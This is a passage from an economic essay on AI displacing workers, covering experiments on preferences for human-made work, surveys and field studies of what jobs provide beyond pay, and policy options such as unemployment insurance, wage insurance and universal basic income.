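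Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which Milena Nikolova and her co-authors asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help with a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone read the same three slogans, but half were told that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI had.

People in the AI group saw the task as slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, or 7 per cent of the typical spread between people. Only 26 per cent of participants offered a slogan of their own, and people in the AI group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a fall of about 13 per cent. They rated the AI slogans as less creative and less persuasive, so being outdone by the machine can't have discouraged them. They seem to have felt that there was less point in joining in. Gans's mechanism, in which the machine does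 the job as well as the worker, would not explain that.

### Paying for the person

Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, starts with customers instead of workers. Starbucks spent years cutting staff and automating its shops, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Customers apparently wanted more than the coffee, which a machine can easily make.

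He connects this with the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the rest of their money on manufactured goods and later on services. The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimate that more than 75 per cent of such shifts come from rising incomes, which change what people want to buy, and the rest from changes in relative prices.

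Imas thinks the next shift will be towards what he calls the relational sector, in which a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He accepts that workers' share of national income may fall and expects only that it will not fall to zero.

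In Restrepo's model, nobody doing supplementary work can earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. A job in which the customer wants a person would escape this limit, because the machine's version is a different product.

Imas supports the argument with experiments. He and Kristof Madarasz measured how much people would pay for a product before and after they learned that a random group of others would not be able to get one. The amount roughly doubled, although the product was the same. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and others were excluded at random, so participants could not take scarcity as a sign of quality. Imas concludes that people like having what others want and cannot have.

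Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value when only one copy existed instead of many, while prints made with AI gained 21 per cent. Imas infers that people see anything AI helped make as reproducible, however few copies exist. He described the result more starkly to Patel, saying that for AI prints it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500. In both versions, scarcity adds more value when a person made the print.

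These experiments fit the artists better than the nurses. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, Imas called performers and art "red herrings" and said that people simply value contact with other people. But patients don't value a nurse for being unavailable to other patients. Nobody else can use the hour a nurse spends with a patient, but the experiments don't show whether patients pay for that exclusivity. Imas concedes to Patel that economists lack the data. To get it, they would have to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it.

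If Imas is right about exclusivity, a one-off print is a positional good. Demand for such goods can still create work, because weavers and tailors could make something different for each customer.

### Would there be enough of these jobs?

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that employers give to humans just because they are human, though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind treats this preference as one of three limits on automation. The second is that even if machines do everything better, it can be efficient to leave people the work in which their disadvantage is smallest. The third is a moral limit on automating tasks with a normative character, such as, perhaps, sentencing a defendant. Moral limits might protect some high-ranking professionals, such as the small share of lawyers who are judges.

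Customers can only pay extra for human work if they know a human did it. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* describes a test in which the novelist Vauhini Vara gave seven readers who knew her work well two passages of her own and two that AI had written to match. None of them identified more than half correctly, and a novelist who had known her writing since college got all four wrong. Creative-writing students who read AI passages imitating 30 authors preferred AI's version nearly two-thirds of the time.

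Nikolova's participants marked down slogans because of a label, so people do care about who made something when they are told, though they may care less when it is a spreadsheet. Knowledge work is also the hardest kind to verify as human, because its product is text or analysis that arrives on a screen, whereas a patient can see that a nurse is human. Imas expects some people to make a living by certifying that humans made things, and a market for human-written reports would need such certifiers.

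The preference for a human also has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference in price. Suppose an accountant charges 200 dollars for a tax return, software does it for 100, and a client would pay 120 more to have a person do it. The client hires the accountant. If the price of the software falls to 10, the client would save 190 by using it, and switches. As machines get cheaper, the premium for a human has to cover nearly all of the human's pay.

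Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in the relational sector. The Burning Glass Institute put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. If half of those white-collar workers had to move there, the relational sector would need to grow by about a third, even before adjusting for jobs that appear in both counts. That is not impossible, but the 50 million jobs are not evidence of a strong preference for humans, since hospitals, for example, employ nurses partly because no machine can wash a patient.

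Trammell doubts that enough money would flow to these jobs. He points out that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. He told Patel that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. But we spend a negligible share of our income on performers, because companies have kept inventing other things to buy.

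Suppose a country spends 80 on things that machines can make and 20 on human services, and AI then doubles its income to 200. If people want only 120 worth of machine-made goods, they can spend the other 80 on human services, whose share doubles to 40 per cent. If companies invent new machine-made goods and people spend 60 of that 80 on them, human services still get 20, which is now a tenth of the economy. Imas accepts that the outcome depends on how fast new machine-made goods appear, and nobody can measure demand for goods that do not yet exist.

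### Work that pays less and ranks lower

Even if there were enough jobs, they might not be comparable to the ones lost. When telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. Imas gave Patel this example as a warning about a slow transition that never looks like an emergency.

He also expects some existing jobs to become relational. AI might take over a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis and leave the doctor to explain the diagnosis and support the patient, and patients may well want a human for that. But by the reasoning that Autor and Thompson applied to inventory clerks, if a machine takes the difficult part of a job, more people can do what remains, and pay falls. Explaining the machine's diagnosis and supporting the patient doesn't require ten years of training, and a kind former secretary might do it as well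 as a doctor.

Billions of people qualify for work whose main requirement is being human. A therapist who has known a patient for ten years is scarcer, because another human could not easily replace her. That kind of scarcity takes years to build, and a displaced lawyer of 50 would be starting with no clients. The new work would make her needed, which a transfer payment alone could not do, but her income and rank would probably be lower than before.

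Some professionals could keep the relational part of their present jobs. Lichtenberg interviewed a data scientist at a medical nonprofit who builds prototypes quickly with AI. He thinks his most irreplaceable work is dealing with cancer surgeons, who can spare him perhaps 15 minutes a day. He may be right, but the surgeons need someone who understands both medicine and statistics, which doesn't mean they want a human. They might prefer a machine if it could do the job in five minutes.

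### When customers care who did the work

The loss Gans describes occurs only if a machine can replace what the worker does for other people. A patient about to hear bad news may want a person beside him who speaks Portuguese. A machine can't be that person, so the translator makes as much difference as ever. A strong preference for humans therefore protects both her wage and the meaning of her work. If the patient only wants to read his instructions, a machine can translate them, and neither is protected.

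Gans's mechanism should therefore dominate where clients want a result and don't mind where it came from, which covers much of knowledge work, including most code, contracts and tax returns. Imas's mechanism should dominate in nursing, therapy and the teaching of small children, provided that people who have grown up with good machines still want humans. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A solicitor may draft a will that software could draft equally well, then sit with the widow while she reads it. Employers will decide how much of each kind their staff do, and the writing experiment suggests that it matters whether people still do some of the thinking.

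The two effects also work at different speeds. A worker can feel replaceable on the day she learns what a machine can do, but spending shifts slowly. The move out of farming took most of a century. Imas told Lichtenberg that "the speed of change really matters" for whether his hopeful version comes true.

Demand for relational work also depends on who has the money. If the gains from AI go to a few owners, relational workers will mostly serve the rich, much as servants did in the nineteenth century. If governments share the gains widely, many more households could pay for a tutor or a therapist, and an accountant who retrains as a music teacher would be more likely to find neighbours who can afford lessons.

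## What studies of job loss, cash payments and paid work show

### Asking people what they would accept

In June and July 2026, Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, worked with the polling organisation More in Common to ask people with jobs what income would make up for losing their job. They surveyed 8,234 working-age adults, roughly 2,000 each in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind also supported the survey. The Indian respondents answered online and were mostly graduates in white-collar jobs, so they do not represent India as a whole.

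Workers rated how important eight features of a job were to them, and Jacobs combined the ratings into four scores. These covered pay and benefits, what he calls intrinsic features (purpose, learning and contributing to society), community at work, and social status or recognition. He then grouped workers by their highest score. A third of workers were in the intrinsic group, 26 per cent in the pay group, 23 per cent in the community group and 17 per cent in the status group.

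These shares probably make pay look less important than it is. Nearly a third of the classified workers had two or three motives tied for the top score, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those motives fewer people rated so highly, which was rarely pay. An accountant who calls both her salary and her colleagues "very important" therefore counts as motivated by community. The status score rests on a single question about social status or recognition, so it can't distinguish valuing rank from valuing being treated as someone who contributes.

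The shares hardly differ between rich and poor workers, or between office and manual workers, and differ more between countries. Pay came first for 38 per cent of American workers but only 19 per cent of Danes. Denmark gives generous support to people who lose their jobs, and Danes were the least afraid that AI would take theirs. Chiang predicted something like this in a thought experiment about a secure society, although Denmark and the United States differ in many other ways.

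Jacobs then asked workers to imagine a guaranteed income that they would receive if they quit their job, while keeping benefits such as health care and a pension. The offer started at 60 per cent of their current salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120 per cent. A slight majority said they would quit at 80 per cent or less, and about three-quarters at 100 per cent or less. A fifth would not quit even at 120 per cent.

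| Main motive | Share of workers | Median accepted, leaving out people who refused every offer | Median, counting them | Refused 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| Pay | 26% | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | 23% | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Status | 17% | 60% | 70% | 17% |

The auction comes close to measuring the compensating payment, because people had to give up the job to get the money. That payment seems to be below salary for most workers, as Korinek and Juelfs suspected, which supports the distribution account. Intrinsic motivation adds little to the payment on average. After allowing for age, income, occupation and country, Jacobs found that intrinsically motivated workers asked for about 2 percentage points more of their salary than pay-motivated workers. When he included people who refused every offer, the difference rose to between 4.6 and 5.8 points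 in his main estimates. On a salary of 60,000 dollars, these differences come to between 1,100 and 3,500 dollars a year.

The average hides the fifth of workers who refused. An employee might turn down 120 per cent of her current salary because she expects to earn more after a promotion. But if that were the main reason, young workers should ask for the most, and workers under 30 asked for the least. People on low incomes refused about as often as people on high incomes. Some of those who refused may be exaggerating, since the money was hypothetical, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

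### Why status-driven workers ask for least

The workers who cared most about status were the cheapest to compensate, although the status account seems to predict that they would be the hardest. Their 60 per cent median was the first and lowest offer in the auction, so at least half of those who accepted any offer took it, and some might have taken less.

Jacobs's explanation is that status-driven workers did not plan to stop working. He asked people how they would spend their time if they were made redundant and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Among status-driven workers, 55 per cent chose paid work or starting a business, while 79 per cent of pay-driven workers chose leisure or travel and 57 per cent of intrinsically motivated workers chose volunteering or caring for others. Once he allowed for age, income and similar differences, status-driven workers were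 only slightly more likely to plan on more paid work than the other groups not driven by pay. He therefore thinks they are also less attached to their present job and more confident of finding another.

The auction doesn't measure how much money status-driven people would need if their whole occupation lost its work, because their low price was for leaving one job while other jobs remained. A status-driven lawyer may accept 60 per cent of her salary because it would let her start her own firm, which she couldn't do if clients no longer needed lawyers. She would also be choosing to leave, which brings no shame, whereas someone whose employer replaces her with software doesn't choose to leave.

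People who thought AI likely to take their job also asked for a smaller payment. The payment fell by 2 to 4 points for each standard deviation of perceived threat, and it fell most steeply among community-driven and intrinsically motivated workers. Gans's model would explain this, because a job is worth less to someone who knows a machine can do it. But a worker who expects to lose her salary anyway may also accept a smaller sum because it is certain. Jacobs points out that pessimism might cause people both to expect to lose their job and to ask for less. If either of the first two explanations is right, a government that waits until people feel threatened could get them to settle for less than the job had been worth to them.

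### Fear of AI and political anger

Jacobs also tested whether losing the non-pay benefits of work makes people angrier about politics than losing money does. Earlier waves of automation pushed some workers towards right-wing populist parties that offered them little redistribution, and one proposed reason is that these workers had lost status.

The group motivated by pay was the most pessimistic, and its members expected AI to harm their country's political system more than the other three groups did. In Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, they were also further left on economic issues and somewhat more likely to believe that the rich and powerful have rigged the system. One would expect this group to be the easiest to compensate, and its members were asking for redistribution.

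Workers who expected AI to replace their own job were less pessimistic about its political effects, the opposite of what Jacobs had predicted. About half of those with non-pay motives who expected to be replaced also thought AI would increase the amount of work in their industry. But workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry did fit his prediction, with greater pessimism about politics in all four groups, by 0.41 standard deviations among pay-driven workers and by 0.48 to 0.54 among the others.

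That difference is modest, and he found it only after changing the measure of threat. The questions about industry and politics also came from the same set and used the same scale, so a person who dislikes AI in general would mark down both. Voting intentions give the theory less support. No group was noticeably more likely than the others to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party. People who feared for their industry were no more likely to do so, and among intrinsically motivated and status-driven workers, those with this fear were less likely. But all of these people still had their jobs, and those who lose them may vote differently.

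### Work and cash in a refugee camp

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, gave people jobs instead of asking them hypothetical questions. The study took place in the camps in Bangladesh where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya settled after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. These refugees cannot legally hold formal jobs, and only 11 per cent of participants had worked at all in the previous month. Participants spent an average of eight waking hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle.

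The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups. The first worked about three days a week for two months, walking through their part of the camp four times a day and counting what their neighbours were doing, which took around two and a half hours. The second received the same money for answering a weekly survey, and the third answered the survey for a small fee. Because the first two groups received equal pay, any difference between them must come from the work.

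The job raised an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. The workers' depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations, almost as large as the gap at the start of the study between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence and those who had not. Workers also felt physically healthier and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. When the two months ended, 69 per cent were willing to work another week for nothing. Most of these workers, though very poor, would have turned down about 2.50 dollars to do an easier activity instead.

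This is the strongest evidence for the status account, because it holds money constant. Workers felt more valuable to their families. The researchers found little sign that the benefit came from meeting people, serving the community or having a fuller day, although they had not designed the experiment to separate these explanations. If they are right, the workers benefited from feeling needed at home. That fits Autor's belief that people would rather earn money than receive the same amount as compensation. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that men gained most.

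The researchers warn against applying the results elsewhere. A laid-off analyst in Chicago can look for work, take a course or visit friends, and unlike the participants, she hasn't fled a massacre. The job in the study was also pleasant and purposeful, with an undemanding employer. Nine in ten people there had no work, so part of the gain may have come from the higher status of having a job, which would shrink if everyone had one.

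In one respect, the camp is closer than most study settings to a whole occupation losing its work. Nearly everyone was unemployed, and nobody could reasonably blame a neighbour for it, since the law forbade them to work. Those who got a job still benefited from it. This is evidence against the idea that losing work becomes harmless once it happens to everyone, though people who had worked all their lives in Myanmar may still have held the expectations about work they had there.

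### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The closest counterpart in a rich country took place in Marienthal, the village that Jahoda had studied in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's public employment service ran a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one, in the municipality that includes the village. It covered residents who had been unemployed for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the program and evaluated its results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

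Participants trained for about eight weeks and then started jobs that fitted their health and abilities. Some took subsidized jobs with regular employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise. Slides by Kasy and Lehner list childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry among the work there. Everyone earned at least the minimum set by collective agreements. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who finished the training turned down the job.

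Only 62 people took part at first, so Kasy and Lehner used three comparisons. They paired similar participants and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start four months earlier. They compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, choosing the weights before the programme began. They also interviewed long-term unemployed people in those towns, who would never get a guaranteed job.

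Participants gained income and economic security. They also reported more structure to their day, more activity and social contact, a stronger sense of collective purpose and more recognition. As the researchers had expected, participants' physical health and their attitudes to risk and trust hardly changed, which suggests that they weren't just answering every question positively. Most of the gains persisted in later years.

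Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise. If every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, the short-term rate would have risen from 3 to 4.5 per cent, an increase the researchers would have noticed. The programme temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28 per cent, and participants' incomes rose by an amount equal to the extra cost.

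This result fits both accounts, because participants received a wage and a job together and Kasy and Lehner had no group that received only the money. People about a month away from starting already reported higher wellbeing, status and social inclusion than similar people elsewhere, which slightly favours the status account because they had not yet earned a wage. But they were probably in training by then, and they knew that their money worries would soon ease.

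The programme is better evidence about people whom employers have rejected for years than about lawyers who have been made redundant. For people rejected for years, a minimum-wage job in a municipal garden raises both income and standing. A lawyer might value having colleagues and a timetable but see the job as proof of how far she had fallen. Nobody has tested whether professionals would accept such jobs, or what kind of job they would be proud to have.

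### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied the OpenResearch trial, which gave 1,000 low-income people in two American states an unconditional 1,000 dollars a month for three years. Another 2,000 received 50 dollars a month. A lottery determined who received each amount. The participants were between 21 and 40, and their household income had averaged about 29,900 dollars, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

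OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants in the trial received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often suggested that people may need a basic income once AI takes over their work.

People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and about 4 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour market. They earned roughly 1,800 dollars a year less, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The researchers asked detailed questions about working conditions and found that people who received the larger payment did not have better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one.

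Recipients used most of the freed time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. In Jacobs's survey, more than half of intrinsically motivated workers said they would volunteer or care for others if they had a guaranteed income. The payments freed only an hour or two a week, much less than losing a job would, so the trial doesn't prove these workers wrong, but it is a reason to give less weight to such plans.

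The effect on wellbeing is less encouraging for the distribution account. In the first year, recipients were happier and less stressed than the control group and had better mental health, but these differences had disappeared by the second. Recipients may have got used to the money or started to worry about it ending. A payment they knew was permanent could have had a longer effect.

This evidence bears only indirectly on displacement, because the payment added to people's wages and did not replace them. The trial shows that extra money had little lasting effect on wellbeing, but it can't show how much worse people would feel if they lost their income and nobody replaced it. According to the evidence database Pathways to Work, 58 per cent of participants had a job when the trial started and 32 per cent had a disability. Few professionals could keep paying a mortgage with 12,000 dollars a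 year, which is 15 per cent of an 80,000-dollar salary and far below the lowest offer in Jacobs's auction.

### What unemployed people lack

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test Jahoda's theory of what jobs provide. It compared how much of each benefit employed and unemployed people reported, then measured how closely each benefit was linked to mental health when the others were held constant.

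Employed and unemployed people differed most on status, by which Jahoda meant feeling valued by the people around you and by society. This is closer to recognition than to rank. The gap was 0.94 standard deviations, so if answers follow a bell curve, the average employed person feels more valued than about 83 per cent of unemployed people. Its size varied widely between studies. Money had the strongest independent link to mental health, followed closely by purpose and daily structure.

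| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Independent link to mental health | Gap × link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column is a rough calculation that Paul and colleagues do not make. It multiplies how much less of each benefit unemployed people have by how much that benefit seems to matter for mental health. On these figures, money accounts for about a third of the difference in mental health that the six benefits predict, and status for about a quarter. If so, fully replacing a displaced worker's income would leave most of the harm in place. But the calculation treats correlations as causes. Depressed people are more likely to lose their jobs and to feel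 that nobody values them, and poverty may make people lose standing and friends. If it does, replacing income would undo more than a third of the harm.

Even so, these figures do not fully support either account. Paul and colleagues conclude that Jahoda was too optimistic in thinking that modern welfare states protected unemployed people from the worst effects of poverty. They also found that the links between these benefits of work and mental health did not depend on years of education. That is some reason to think the results apply to graduates, although few of the studies dealt specifically with well-paid professionals.

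Retired people reported much less social contact and activity than employed people, and less purpose, but only slightly less status. Homemakers didn't differ significantly from employed people on any of the benefits, and they felt much more valued than unemployed people did. Having no job therefore doesn't by itself make people feel worthless, but unemployment does so more than retirement or homemaking.

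Paul and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation. Students are preparing for jobs, and many homemakers are on leave from one, so the standing of both groups may depend on employment. If AI removed the jobs that students expect to get, a university course might no longer give them the same purpose and respect.

### Unemployed people who retire

Hetschko and colleagues followed unemployed Germans into retirement using a survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. They compared 696 people who had been unemployed for a long time before retiring with 2,108 who had been working. They included only people who said they did not intend to work again.

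When long-term unemployed people retired, their life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while that of people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. By comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points. Retirement closed about a third of the gap between the two groups, and much of the rest reflects existing differences, such as in health and education. On the economics site VoxEU, the researchers wrote that the long-term unemployed returned to the level they had reported before losing their jobs.

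Money explains little of this, because their incomes rose by only about 6 per cent and the result held after allowing for that. The researchers explain the gain by arguing that people of working age feel they ought to have a job and retired people don't. Men gained more than women, which fits this explanation because men have been under more pressure to work. Women gained almost nothing unless they had been unemployed before. In a summary of further checks, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was larger among people who had no choice about retiring, which makes it less likely that the result arose because happier people chose to retire.

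A supporter of the distribution account could answer that a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit even when it pays the same. Pensioners don't have to prove that they are looking for work, and people who had been job-hunting seemed to gain more. Part of the rise may be relief from pressure and uncertainty. An unconditional payment could give people of working age the same relief, although it could not by itself give them a respectable social identity.

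Unemployment also seems to lower people's ratings of their lives more than it worsens their daily mood. An earlier study by Knabe and others, which Hetschko and colleagues describe, found that long-term unemployed people had about as many good and bad feelings during the day as people with jobs. They spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, which made up for feeling sadder while doing them. Yet they rated their lives as a whole much lower. Measuring only daily mood would miss most of the harm, though measuring only life satisfaction might exaggerate it.

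The retirement study supports the status account's claim that money is not the only loss, but not the conclusion that only a job can restore what people have lost, because these people recovered without one. However, they were about 60 years old, and only a fifth of them had a degree. They could also become retirees, a socially accepted role that is not open to a 40-year-old programmer. Hetschko and colleagues say their findings are no argument for compulsory retirement, because nobody can force a person to accept it.

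### When a whole profession loses its work

Most of the people in these studies were poor or long-term unemployed, and most lived among others who still had jobs. Professionals displaced by AI would lose higher incomes, and many of their colleagues would lose theirs at the same time.

Jacobs's data suggest that professionals may be a little harder to compensate. Among white-collar workers, 21 per cent refused an offer of 120 per cent of their salary, against 17 per cent of manual and service workers. Intrinsic motivation added most to the payment required by professionals, technicians and managers. Forty per cent of white-collar workers also thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, against 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

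Losing a job may be easier to bear when many others lose theirs too. Hetschko and colleagues cite British research by the economist Andrew Clark, which found that the difference in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people is smaller where unemployment is high. Other researchers have found the same in Australia, Germany and South Africa. Unemployed people were unhappier where local voters were keener to cut unemployment benefits, which suggests a stronger belief that people ought to work. If thousands of accountants lost their jobs in the same year, few people would think any one of them had failed.

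But Clark's finding concerns regions, where unemployment affects people in many occupations. If AI displaces accountants while nurses and electricians stay busy, an accountant's former colleagues will understand her position, but her neighbours will still be working. An accountant who lost her job in 2009 was still an accountant and could expect to work as one again. If employers no longer need accountants at all, she also loses her profession and the prospect of returning to it, and none of these studies measures that loss.

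Nobody has yet given displaced professionals their full former income and measured how they fared. Paying 500 accountants 80,000 dollars a year for three years would cost 120 million dollars, about three times what participants in the OpenResearch trial received. Such a trial would also have to choose whole towns or professions at random, because 500 scattered recipients would still be living among friends who had kept their jobs.

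## Policies that follow from the distribution account

On the distribution account, governments should replace any income that displaced workers have lost and, if the gains from AI have gone to the owners of the machines, give more people a share of the ownership. In the earlier example, where AI doubled output from 100 to 200, restoring workers' former income took a transfer of 20, and restoring their former share of total income took 80. Insurance suits the aim of restoring income because it pays people according to what they lost, while basic incomes and public wealth funds suit the aim of restoring shares because they pay everybody out of the gains.

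The choice of policy also depends on how long the losses last. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu recommends longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance if AI raises unemployment only temporarily, and an income guarantee if it leaves large numbers of people permanently out of work. Nobody yet knows which will happen, so she wants a system that can do both.

### Unemployment insurance

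In the United States, employers pay for unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own benefits. Someone who loses a job and is looking for another receives part of the old wage, in most states for up to 26 weeks. Some states' benefits are much less generous than others'. In 2025, Florida paid at most 275 dollars a week, for as few as 12 weeks.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three fellow Democrats published a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 per cent of a worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

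An accountant on 80,000 dollars a year earns 20,000 a quarter. Three-quarters of that, spread over 13 weeks, is 1,154 dollars a week. But in a state where the average weekly wage is 1,500 dollars, the maximum benefit could be 1,000, which is 65 per cent of her old pay. A clerk on 40,000 would get 577 a week, the full 75 per cent. A lawyer on 200,000 would also get 1,000, or 26 per cent. Among displaced workers who reach the maximum, the insurance replaces a smaller share of pay for those who earned more.

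Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks under the bill if unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The national rate in November was 4 per cent. In a labour force of about 170 million, that increase would mean about 7.7 million more unemployed people, equal to nearly a quarter of the white-collar workforce that the Burning Glass Institute counted. AI could therefore eliminate the jobs in several professions before anyone received longer benefits.

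The bill would help some displaced workers sooner. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes Transition Wages, a programme for people who retrain after AI displaces them. Blake reports that it would give them up to 26 extra weeks of support, and cites a Roll Call article that puts the limit at two years.

Before a worker can receive Transition Wages, somebody has to decide that AI caused the job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance required a similar finding about imports, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was supposed to help. The effect of AI on jobs is harder to trace than the effect of imports. Partners at a law firm who don't replace a retiring paralegal may not know whether software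 was the reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this difficulty by proposing better support for people who lose a job for any reason.

Ordinary unemployment insurance also misses people who have not legally lost a job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that claimants generally need enough earnings over the previous 12 months, which rules out graduates who never found a first job. Wyden's bill includes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the main scheme, such as gig workers, and it might also cover some graduates.

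Employers who lay off more people pay higher unemployment insurance contributions, but AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that these increases are often capped. A company that replaces thousands of staff can therefore leave others to pay part of the cost. Displacement also shrinks the payrolls that fund the insurance while more people claim benefits. Under Wyden's proposals, the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, and a separate excise tax on data-centre operators would raise money for displaced workers.

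Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, object that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for workers and raised costs for society, and that a bigger safety net could keep millions out of work. Their first objection has some force against retraining, which was most of what Trade Adjustment Assistance offered, but less against cash, which is meant to cover expenses such as the mortgage. On the second, Marinescu notes that research generally finds limited effects on work, and that these effects matter less if jobs are scarce anyway.

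In October Blake gave the bill long odds in a committee that Republicans controlled.

### Insurance against a lower wage

Most displaced workers eventually find another job, but often a worse-paid one. Wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The economist Robert Litan has argued for it since at least 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed covering roughly half the loss, up to 10,000 dollars a year, for up to two years after a worker lost a job. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) sets out a costed plan for workers whom AI displaces.

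On the 2001 terms, an accountant whose pay falls from 80,000 dollars to 50,000 would be insured for half the loss, or 15,000, but the limit reduces her payment to 10,000. Her income is then 60,000 until the insurance runs out and 50,000 afterwards. If 500,000 people like her lost their jobs each year and quickly found new ones, about a million would be receiving payments at any time, at a cost of 10 billion dollars a year.

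Wage insurance has a great advantage over unemployment benefit because it pays people for going back to work. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small version for workers over 50. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work faster and earned more in total over the following years. The economists calculated that the scheme paid for itself.

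The evidence for wage insurance is better than for most policies in this field, though it comes from an economy in which displaced factory workers could find other jobs. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* recommends federal wage insurance for people in mid-career or later, because retraining alone may not restore their income. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find work, or to new graduates, who have no earlier wage to insure. The payments also stop after two years, while an accountant's loss of expertise may be permanent. In the future that Autor and Thompson describe, where most people have nothing to sell, wage insurance would cover almost nobody.

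### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) pays every adult the same amount, whether or not they work. Graduates and freelancers receive as much as accountants, and no one has to determine what caused a job loss.

The usual American proposal is 1,000 dollars a month. The United States has about 260 million adults, so the yearly cost is

260 million × $12,000 = $3.12 trillion

The UBI would cost roughly a tenth of everything the country produces. If owners of capital receive 40 per cent of national income, funding it entirely from their income would take a quarter of what they receive, on top of the taxes they already pay. No country has introduced a permanent UBI.

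Very little of the money spent on equal payments would go to people displaced by AI. In the harshest of the four scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), 6 per cent fewer people work and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Six per cent of American workers is about 10 million people, and their payments would come to 120 billion dollars, less than 4 per cent of the total. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* objects that equal payments would use up the revenue from AI regardless of need, and also objects to them on grounds of dignity.

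Yet the payment is too small for a displaced professional such as the accountant, and a government can't solve this by raising everyone's payment. Replacing 80 per cent of her pay would take 64,000 dollars a year, and giving every adult that amount would cost 16.6 trillion dollars a year, about half of national output. A universal payment can keep everyone out of poverty, but to make up for large individual losses a government has to pay people different amounts, as insurance does.

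Defenders of UBI can answer that most of the 3.12 trillion dollars is not a cost in the ordinary sense, because it would go back to the people who paid it in tax. A nurse who pays 10,000 dollars more in tax and receives 12,000 gains only 2,000. How much money moves from some people to others depends on the tax.

### Why the tax matters more than the payment

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals for an economy in which machines can do every valuable task. It finds that an equal payment to everyone does not, by itself, change the spread of incomes as measured by the variance, which depends on how far each income is from the average. If everyone receives 30,000 dollars more, the average also rises by 30,000, so each income is as far from it as before.

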